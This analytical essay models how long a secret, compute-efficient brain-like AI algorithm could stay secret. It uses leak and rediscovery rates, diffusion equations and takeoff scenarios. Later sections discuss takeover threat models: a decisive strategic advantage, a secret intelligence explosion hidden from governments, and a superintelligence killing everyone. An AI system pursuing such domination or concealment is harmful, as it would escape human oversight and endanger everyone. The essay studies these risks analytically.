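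He thinks the requirement could be another hundred times lower, though he doesn't show how he got that number. He reasons that programmers would run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that run it. He compares this with emulators of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. Reproducing the console exactly took a 3-gigahertz computer, while emulators that only played the games properly had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

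Memory is a weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first calculated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit is higher than the 16 gigabytes he had assumed the computer would have, but he didn't change his 75% figure.

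A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so by analogy training should take about 20 times as much compute as a year of work. Byrnes quotes an estimate that this ratio is several hundred million for language models. In 2025 he guessed that the new method would need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²².

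At the speed Byrnes gives for the graphics card, 2 × 10²² operations would take more than seven years, so training on a single card is practical only if the method needs less compute. Byrnes says one card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten would need 23 days at full speed and cost about $11,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A real training run might take two or three times as long and cost proportionally more, but many individuals could still afford it.

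These figures could be far too low. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss one of the principles that make the brain so efficient and compensate with brute-force computation. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly because of memory. In early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is about 3,000 times Byrnes's limit, even though the test for human-level AI was easier than doing von Neumann's work.

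Byrnes also assumes, in estimating the compute needed to run the AI, that researchers have had about three years to improve the method after it became widely known. The first working version could need much more compute. He expects the improvements to take longer if the method is kept secret, because fewer people would be working on them.

### Objections and replies

If such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would probably have found it by now. Byrnes conceded that technologies with huge profit potential rarely appear suddenly, long after people could have invented them, but he cited wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that no one had solved despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a problem can be hard even if its solution looks simple afterwards.

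The Riemann hypothesis has since been solved. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* had described the problem as no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The proof supports Byrnes's claim that people can infer little from a long lack of progress about when a solution will come.

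Byrnes also predicted that language models would help researchers find the new algorithm only as search engines and programming tools do, and would not become independent researchers. The mathematics of autumn 2026, including this proof, makes both predictions look doubtful, though a conjecture is an easier target than a learning algorithm because it states exactly what to prove.

*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean and that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Five days later, there was a version that independent computer checks confirmed and that had 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. If a learning algorithm shrank in the same way, it would become easier to leak as its discoverers came to understand it.

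Other critics doubt that the brain's algorithm is simple. Evolution improves a design in small steps, so the brain probably contains many separate innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Someone who found a few of them would have a partial version, which would warn rivals that the full algorithm was on its way. One reply is that people may not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved, so a partial version may not work, just as a copy of a steam engine may do nothing until the last part is in place.

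Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that an algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took many years to get from those ideas to today's models. His objection also matters for secrecy, because a thief could easily steal 30 pages but might still need much of the work that came afterwards.

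Language models may already use the cortex's main principles, in which case there may be no large secret left to keep. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, has written that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well, which may mean that the choice of algorithm matters little and most gains come from scale. Byrnes replies that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, whereas people can create things they have never seen. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new sign language with its own grammar.

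The objection that matters most for secrecy is that showing a new method works would take a lot of compute. Greenblatt expects early versions to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. On Byrnes's figures, training one would take about as much compute as GPT-4, or at least $11 million of chip time. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to build a powerful system on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also notes that programs for the board game Go improved gradually. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

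Byrnes thinks most of the difficult work comes before the method can do anything impressive, so little would remain once people noticed it. The history of machine learning gives Greenblatt some support. The benefits of multi-query attention became clear only as models grew, and Muon had to be modified before it worked in large ones. But both were improvements to language models, and Byrnes is predicting a method whose performance depends on compute in a different way.

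### What would make the secret easy or hard to keep

Of the four properties that RAND's researchers list, size matters most for secrecy. One person can remember all of a method that fits in a few pages, but if the method consists of a thousand interacting details, a departing employee might remember only some of them. Byrnes's evidence is compatible with a method of either size.

Only a few people might know the method. The core teams behind GPT-3, o1's reasoning research and the protein-structure model OpenDDE ranged from seven to 25 people. Byrnes's estimate of at most 30 person-years fits a team of this size. Investors, directors and security staff would also learn that something important had happened, but they would not need to know how the method worked.

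Neuroscientists have already published much of the groundwork. Byrnes expects that once people understand in outline how the brain learns, they will quickly be able to fill in the details from some 100,000 existing papers. If so, even a partial leak would be dangerous, because a rival that learned only which theory of the cortex was right could look up much of the rest. But published groundwork does not guarantee rediscovery. The mathematical object that helped to speed up matrix multiplication in 2026 had been in print since 1987.

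Customers would notice if an AI product learned their work over a few days the way a new colleague does, and competitors would ask how it was possible. But if it ran only on the developer's servers, they could not work out the training method from its answers. The developer could also hide the low running cost by charging as much as everyone else. Byrnes expects no product, because he thinks the researchers will probably reach superintelligence while they are still testing.

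A team that trains on ten chips needs no data centre, large engineering staff or unusual orders from Nvidia, so outsiders have little to notice. But anyone else who learns the method doesn't need these things either, so they could copy it quickly. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how. All of them would also have the resources to look for the method themselves.

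### A survival model

A simple model shows how these risks combine. Suppose N insiders know the method and each has a yearly chance p of leaking it to a rival. Let r be the yearly rate at which someone else rediscovers it, and v the extra rate at which rivals work it out from a product. If the rates are constant and the risks independent, the chance that the secret lasts for t years is:

e^(−(Np + r + v)t)

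The rates add up because any one of these events is enough to end the secret. The time by which the secret has an even chance of being out is:

median = 0.693 / (Np + r + v)

For example, a secret might have 20 insiders who each have a 2% yearly chance of leaking it, a rediscovery rate of 0.5 per year, and no product. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a discovery like this. The leak rate is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 per year, which brings the total rate to 0.9. The median time before the secret gets out is then 0.77 years, or about nine months, and the chance of it lasting a full year is 41%.

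If the developer then releases a product and v becomes 2, the total rises to 2.9 and the median time remaining falls to about three months, however long the secret has already lasted.

Staff turnover at the leading AI companies is about 11% to 20% a year, and 60% of those who recently left DeepMind went to three direct competitors. With 15% turnover and the same 60% share, about 9% of insiders would join a rival each year. The example's 2% therefore corresponds to between a fifth and a quarter of them passing the method on. If they all did, p would be 0.09.

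Outsiders typically took about four years to rediscover GCHQ's secret cryptography, which corresponds to an r of 0.17. Cottier guessed that someone else would have taken six months to discover a model like GPT-3, which corresponds to an r of about 1.4. The v of 2 matches the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and the release of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

| Assumption | Np | r | v | Median | Chance of lasting two years |
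|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 months | 17% |
| After a product release | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 months | 0.3% |
| Only five insiders | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 14 months | 30% |
| Every insider who joins a rival reveals the method | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 months | 1% |
| Nobody leaks | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 17 months | 37% |
| Rediscovery as slow as for GCHQ's methods | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0 | 15 months | 32% |
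| Rediscovery as fast as Cottier's guess for GPT-3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 5 months | 3% |

In the example, perfect security less than doubles the median time the algorithm stays secret, because it does not change the chance that others rediscover it. Security matters more when many people know the method or insiders are likely to talk.

The model is consistent with the one AI secret that has a reasonably clear history, OpenAI's reasoning method. If 50 people at OpenAI knew the method, then with the example's p and r it had a 29% chance of staying secret for the ten months that it did. A single case can't confirm the inputs.

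### Where the model could mislead

The risks of a leak from different insiders are correlated. Colleagues sometimes leave together, as OpenAI's Zurich team did, and one hacked server can expose what everyone on the team knows. Adding a twentieth person to a group that already shares all its files may therefore add less risk than the formula implies, while a quarrel among founders can add much more.

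The true rates are also uncertain, which makes very long periods of secrecy more likely than the table suggests. In the example, the chance of lasting three years is 7% if r is exactly 0.5. If r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the chance rises to 12%. Some discoveries are hard for anyone else to make, and those stay secret longest.

When the secret gets out, it may reach only one other developer. A rival that steals or rediscovers the method has strong reasons to hide it too, so the original discoverer loses its monopoly without knowing it, and other developers still don't know about the method. If the second developer also has 20 insiders, the leak rate doubles to 0.8, and the median time until a third developer gets the method is a little over six months. The method could therefore take well over a year to become widely known, even if the first developer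 was the only one to have it for just nine months.

Leaks also differ in how much they help rivals. While the method can do nothing that language models can't, a rival who hears about it may not care. The same information becomes far more valuable once it comes with a demonstration, so p probably starts low and rises just as the secret begins to matter.

A demonstration would also raise r, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 seems to have done for reasoning models. An insider could have the same effect by saying only that the company had succeeded. Outsiders can even learn something when a well-known group suddenly stops publishing.

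Finally, a rival may already have the method on the day of the discovery. The formula gives a 100% chance of sole possession at the start, but no discoverer could be sure of that.

### An academic, a start-up and a secured laboratory

If Byrnes is right about where progress comes from, the discoverer could well be an academic who publishes. The model hardly applies to this case, because the academic would reveal the algorithm deliberately rather than by accident. The lead would last as long as it took to write the paper, probably a few months. The academic might also publish the central idea years before anyone, including the academic, realised how powerful it was. The secret lead would then begin only when a reader saw how to use the idea, and it would be fragile because anyone else could read the same paper.

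An academic who recognised the danger could try to keep the algorithm secret. For a group of five, the table gives a median of 14 months of secrecy. That may be optimistic, because students need publications to get jobs, and university groups rarely have secure computers or confidentiality rules.

Flourish, an American start-up, is already looking for what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm". Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of it coming from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Wired's June 2026 report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, describes plans for neuroscientists to run their own laboratory experiments alongside AI researchers. Reardon wants an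 artificial brain that keeps learning and runs on 50 watts or less. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single chip for training AI uses more than 30 times as much as the brain.

Flourish had not worked out how to build such a system when Wired visited. Unlike an academic, however, a start-up like Flourish can pay people to stay, keep experimental results private and develop the method without applying for grants. If its laboratory finds something about the brain that is missing from the public literature, the algorithm will be harder for rivals to rediscover.

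The company keeps only its methods secret, though. Competitors know what it is looking for and who is funding it. It also plans to release products along the way, which would help pay for the research but show outsiders how much progress it had made. Its investors will eventually want a return, so v is unlikely to stay at zero for long. If a start-up with the example's inputs waited six months before releasing a product, the secret would last a median of about seven months after discovery, compared with nine if it released nothing.

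A large laboratory with strong security could have a much lower p. Suppose 50 people know the method and each has a 0.2% yearly chance of leaking it, a tenth of the example's rate. The leak rate is 0.1 a year, the same as for the five academics, and the median is again 14 months. The laboratory's advantages are that it can resist hackers and afford to sell nothing based on the discovery, but it would have to set up its security beforehand.

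Such a laboratory might also be slower to make the discovery. Brain-like learning draws on neuroscience, mathematics and engineering, and strict compartmentalization keeps specialists in different fields from sharing ideas. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could plausibly make the discovery first, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones.

At first, r is roughly the same for all three discoverers, since it depends mainly on how many other people are looking. More money for the search therefore shortens everyone's expected lead. Flourish's $500 million may help it find the algorithm, but the publicity may also persuade others to start looking.

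### AI researchers searching in parallel

AI systems that do research could raise r sharply. If AI agents made every rival laboratory's search ten times faster, r in the example would rise from 0.5 to 5 a year, and the median would fall from nine months to about seven weeks.

The gain is smaller if part of the work can't be accelerated. Suppose half the time is spent waiting for training runs and only the other half becomes ten times faster. The whole search then becomes 1.8 times faster, r rises to 0.9, and the median is about six months. The search for an algorithm that needs little compute would be closer to the case where all the work is accelerated, because laboratories with large clusters could test thousands of small versions at once and would spend little time waiting for results.

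The first evidence of how often rival AI systems reach the same result comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, about four hours apart. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day") that the proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps. Anthropic said that an internal version of Claude had found its proof, written the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

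A month earlier, on 26 October, both companies had announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). This 27-year-old conjecture held, roughly, that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

Two such coincidences within a month suggest a high r, but they don't show that the searches were independent. One company may have had its result for weeks and released it on hearing that the other was about to publish. Both may also have built on the same recent breakthrough, or learned from gossip which problems could now be solved. The differences between the VP ≠ VNP proofs make simple copying unlikely, but a rumour that a proof existed could have prompted a second search. Such coincidences also don't always happen. No other company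 announced its own proof of the Riemann hypothesis alongside Anthropic's.

A learning algorithm may be harder for AI systems to find than a proof, because they would have no exact statement to aim at and a promising small experiment could fail at a larger scale. Systems trained on similar data may also overlook the same ideas. If they all favour variations on the transformer, running a million of them would add less to r than running a million that explored more varied ideas. Byrnes, who doubts that language models will ever do such research on their own, would expect little change.

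The search could also intensify suddenly. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten commented that the big laboratories are content to scale up their present models for now, but could all start looking for a new approach if scaling stopped working. They would then be searching at the same time, with similar AI researchers and far more compute than the problem needs.

The discoverer can learn something about r from how it made the discovery. If it found the algorithm by asking a widely available model a question that any competitor might ask, it should expect competitors to get the same answer soon. If the discovery depended on an unpublished experiment or one person's unusual idea, the algorithm would probably stay secret for longer.

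## Whether a secret lead could last long enough to matter

Nine months of secrecy, the median in the example with 20 insiders, would be plenty for some purposes and far too little for others. Suppose the method stays secret for S months, a rival that then learns it takes R months to build a working version, and the discoverer needs U months to achieve its aim. The lead is long enough if:

S + R > U

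If the secret ends because a rival rediscovers the method, R is close to zero, since the rival already has it. Even after a leak, R might be only a month or two for a method that requires just ten chips for training. U starts at the discovery and includes the time needed to turn the method into a useful system, so the discoverer could use up much of its lead before gaining anything from it.

### What a leader might want the time for

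A company that wants to make money has no minimum U, because every month without competition is worth something. But it can't earn much without selling a product, and selling one would shorten the secret's life. Selling is still usually better than hoarding. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace (2014) suggests that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to gain power. In a guest note to the guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains that a technology is more useful when used at a larger scale, so a small group normally sells or leases it.

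A long enough lead could give a developer time for safety work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) imagines a team that needs six months to design, build and test its safeguards after the rest of its AI is working. In a close race, the team could lose its lead to a less careful one if it paused for those six months. A long lead would also let the team accept safeguards that make the AI less effective, such as ones that make it run a hundred times slower. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety and that one to two months would leave none.

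In the example with 20 insiders, the secret has a 64% chance of lasting six months. If the team needs a year to build the AI before its six months of safety work can begin, U is 18 months and the chance falls to 26%. These chances would be slightly higher if other developers needed a month or two to reproduce the breakthrough after a leak.

A developer can deliberately use a lead to spend more time on safety only if it knows it has one, and OpenAI may not have known that it was ahead on reasoning models. But in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. By that logic, a leader that keeps quiet may avoid giving its rivals a reason to neglect safety.

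The most ambitious use of a lead is to gain an advantage that no rival could ever reverse. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. How long this would take depends mainly on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human ability, a period researchers call takeoff.

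### How quickly the leader's AI could improve

If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom's book gauges what size of lead is realistic by comparing when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies. The gaps included one month for human spaceflight, four months for satellites, 49 months for the atomic bomb and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Spies and public information often helped the follower.

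In a takeoff of intermediate length, whether a lead lasts long enough to matter depends largely on whether progress speeds up along the way. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", when it starts contributing more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence in month 12. Its rival, six months behind, reaches the crossover only in month 15.

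*Superintelligence* also gives a mathematical example in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system. The AI's ability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the AI's own growing effort adds to its developers', so the next doubling takes 7.5 months and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. If a rival stays six months behind on the same path, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the rival at the crossover, 2.3 times as capable a year later, and about eight times as capable 17 months after the crossover.

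Byrnes expects a rapid takeoff even without this feedback loop, because he thinks the new algorithm will be easy to improve once it does anything impressive. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take zero to two years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run. He thinks developers who chose to go slowly would gain months at best, and only if one group was far ahead and kept the algorithm very secret. If he is right, a secret lead of ordinary length could be enough for domination but leave little time for safety work.

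In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects the change to be more gradual. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first. Weaker AI systems would therefore transform the world before the most powerful one arrived. His proposed test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious to everyone. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

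The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there may be no such warning. In comments on Christiano's essay, he writes that he expects ordinary economic growth to continue until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. One of his reasons, which *Superintelligence* quotes, is that the difference between a dull person and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI that improves steadily could cross that range in about a month.

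Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008 about whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else, in essays collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference, as long as the design was reasonable. In a passage that Grace quotes, he says that getting many details right matters much more. If Hanson is right, a project is unlikely to gain a large lead by keeping a single discovery secret.

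The history of language models mostly supports Hanson and Christiano, because even the transformer's large advantage emerged gradually. OpenAI's matrix multiplication result offers some support for the other side. A single new principle brought a far larger improvement than the one before it, which shows that intellectual progress can come in sudden jumps.

### Intelligence explosions in secret

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. A company that started one might want to hide it, because publicity could lead rivals to race harder, thieves to target the company, and a worried government to shut the project down or take it over. The company would also have less reason to sell its best models, which might be worth more as researchers than as products. It could keep selling weaker ones to pay its bills.

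AI workers might make the secret easier to keep. Bostrom observes in his book that an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A company could record everything its AI workers wrote, erase their memories after each task and prevent them from contacting anyone outside. A few scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, so fewer people could leak the method.

However, a thief who stole the weights of a model that does AI research would get its research ability as well as whatever it had learned about the company's methods. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal such a model just before an intelligence explosion and use it to start its own. R would then be close to zero, because China would not need to rebuild anything.

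People outside the company might not notice in time. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but one running AI systems that do research looks much like one that serves customers. An employee who raised the alarm could sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. The company would still have to raise money without showing investors its best work, hide the project from foreign intelligence agencies and prevent its own staff from objecting publicly. A large secret project therefore seems possible but difficult, though one based on an efficient algorithm would be easier to hide.

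AI systems that do research would shorten both the time a secret lasts and the time the leader needs to make use of it. In the example with 20 insiders, making rivals' search ten times faster cuts the chance of six months' secrecy from 64% to 7%. But if the leader's own work also goes ten times faster, a six-month job takes 18 days, and the chance of finishing it before the secret gets out is 76%. If only half of the job can go faster, it takes 3.3 months and the chance is 23%. Safety testing could easily be a job that only partly speeds up, because some problems may appear only after people have used a system for a while.

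### How diffusion limits a lead

A whole stream of discoveries leaks differently from a single secret. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this while studying how long an agreement between rival countries to pause AI development could hold. A follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows:

follower's speed = own research + d × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

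The last term represents diffusion, which closes a fraction d of the gap each month. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its AI systems improve. The case with constant speeds is simpler and shows the main effect.

Let the leader advance at speed g, let the follower's own research proceed at speed a, and call the gap G. Each month the leader adds g to the gap, while the follower removes a by research and dG by diffusion:

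monthly change in G = g − a − dG

A small gap grows and a large one shrinks, until the change is zero. The gap then stays at:

G = (g − a) / d

Both sides now advance at speed g, so the follower reaches the leader's present level after G/g months. That is the lag:

lag = (1 − a/g) / d

If g = 1, a = 0.5 and d = 0.1, with capability measured in months of progress at the leader's original speed, the gap settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the lag is five months. If the leader triples its speed and nothing else changes, the gap grows fivefold, to 2.5/0.1 = 25. The lag rises only to 25/3, or about 8.3 months, because the leader now covers the same distance in a third of the time. The gap can grow without limit as the leader speeds up, but the lag can never settle above 1/d, which is ten months here.

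| Case | g | a | d | Gap | Lag (months) | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Leader three times faster | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| Both three times faster | 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Original speeds, half the diffusion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Leader three times faster, half the diffusion | 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 16.7 | 35.8 |

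When the leader speeds up, the lag at first shrinks even though the gap in ability grows. The wider gap gives the follower more to learn from, so it quickly makes the advances that the leader had made slowly. In the example, the lag falls from 5 months to 3.75 during the first 3.75 months, while the gap grows from 5 to 11.25. Someone who watched only the lag would think the follower was catching up. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore weak evidence that the gap in ability is also steady.

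Tighter secrecy lowers d. Halving d eventually doubles both the gap and the lag. When d is 0.05, the gap takes about 14 months to move halfway to its new level, so a company that improves its security now might see little benefit for a year. If d fell to zero, the gap would never level off, and at the original speeds the lag would grow by half a month every month.

The last column of the table matters for safety because it shows how long the leader could stop improving its AI and still be ahead. This time, which Gan derives as ln(1 + dG/a)/d, is longer than the original lag because diffusion weakens as the follower gets closer. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. In that scenario, d is 10.6% a month and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both figures come from fitting the model to assumed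 lags, so they aren't measurements of how fast AI methods spread.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already recognized that much depends on the leak rate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive even if progress is gradual, provided AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster. Three years at ten times the usual speed would bring 30 years of ordinary progress, as would 0.3 years at a hundred times. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner illustrates the effect of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology with the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war.

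Faster research helps the leader only to the extent that it speeds up more than leaking does, so Kokotajlo's argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times faster. In the diffusion equation, if g and a both rise tenfold while d stays the same, the gap grows tenfold and the lag stays at five months. If d also rises tenfold, the gap stays at 5 and the lag shrinks to two weeks.

The equation also assumes that diffusion always grows in proportion to the gap, but a follower that is years behind may not understand the leader's latest methods or have the systems to use them. *Superintelligence* compares such a follower to a cyclist who has dropped too far back for the riders ahead to shelter him from the wind. When this happens, d falls as the gap widens, and a large lead can become permanent.

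The equation fits a single compact algorithm even less well. Rivals would learn almost nothing until the secret got out and then almost everything, so d would jump from near zero to a high value within weeks. How long the secret lasted would therefore matter far more than the average rate of diffusion.

### Whether compute decides who leads

The strongest objection is that secrecy matters little because the developer with the most compute will lead anyway. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains most of the performance of the best language models, which supports this objection. Bostrom's paper on openness makes the related point that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their access to compute and data.

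The diffusion equation partly supports this. If the follower's own research is nearly as fast as the leader's, with a = 0.9 and g = 1, the lag is one month when d is 0.1 and only two when d is 0.05. Gan finds something similar in the full model, where a follower with the leader's compute that starts six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch a leader that stops, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

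But secrecy can extend a lead over a weaker follower more than an advantage in chips can. In Gan's main scenario, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for restrictions on chips, lengthens it only to 13.3 months. This ranking depends on the assumption that the follower gets most of its progress from the leader.

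The objection is much weaker for an efficient general learning algorithm, because rivals would already have enough compute for training and would lack only the method. Bostrom also thinks one company is more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's chips. A small group is more likely to find the breakthrough first if the groundwork is public and only one insight is missing than if every developer has to do everything alone.

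Compute becomes important again once the AI is running. Suppose each copy needs one chip and does the work of one researcher. A start-up with 1,000 chips would have the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, while a rival with a million chips would have a million as soon as it learned the method. The rival could then match nine months of the start-up's labour in under seven hours. Research doesn't divide up that neatly, and the start-up's AI might have improved a great deal in nine months. Still, a leak would help the largest companies most, so a small company that made the discovery would have to use its lead before they learned the method.

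The discoverer could try to solve this problem by buying more hardware. At an assumed price of $2,000 each, a billion dollars would buy 500,000 gaming cards. If Byrnes is right that one card can run one first-rate scientist, those cards could run 500,000 of them, ignoring the cost of electricity and buildings. The same money would employ 2,000 human researchers for a year at $500,000 each, so the AI workforce would be 250 times as large. In his note for Grace's guide, Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI scientists would reach that figure if they also worked 40 times as fast as people.

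A reader of the guide objected that 10,000 was too high, because a project could dominate by overpowering the world's armed forces without outproducing its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But he accepted that a sudden change in which resources matter could have the same effect. If research by AI quickly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

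This assumes that the algorithm needs little compute from the start. If Greenblatt is right that the first powerful version will need a large cluster, the companies with the most chips would have the advantage in both training and running it, and a small discoverer would need a partner. Even if training takes little compute, running the algorithm on hundreds of thousands of chips would attract attention, so a small group might have to choose between using its discovery on a large scale and keeping it secret.
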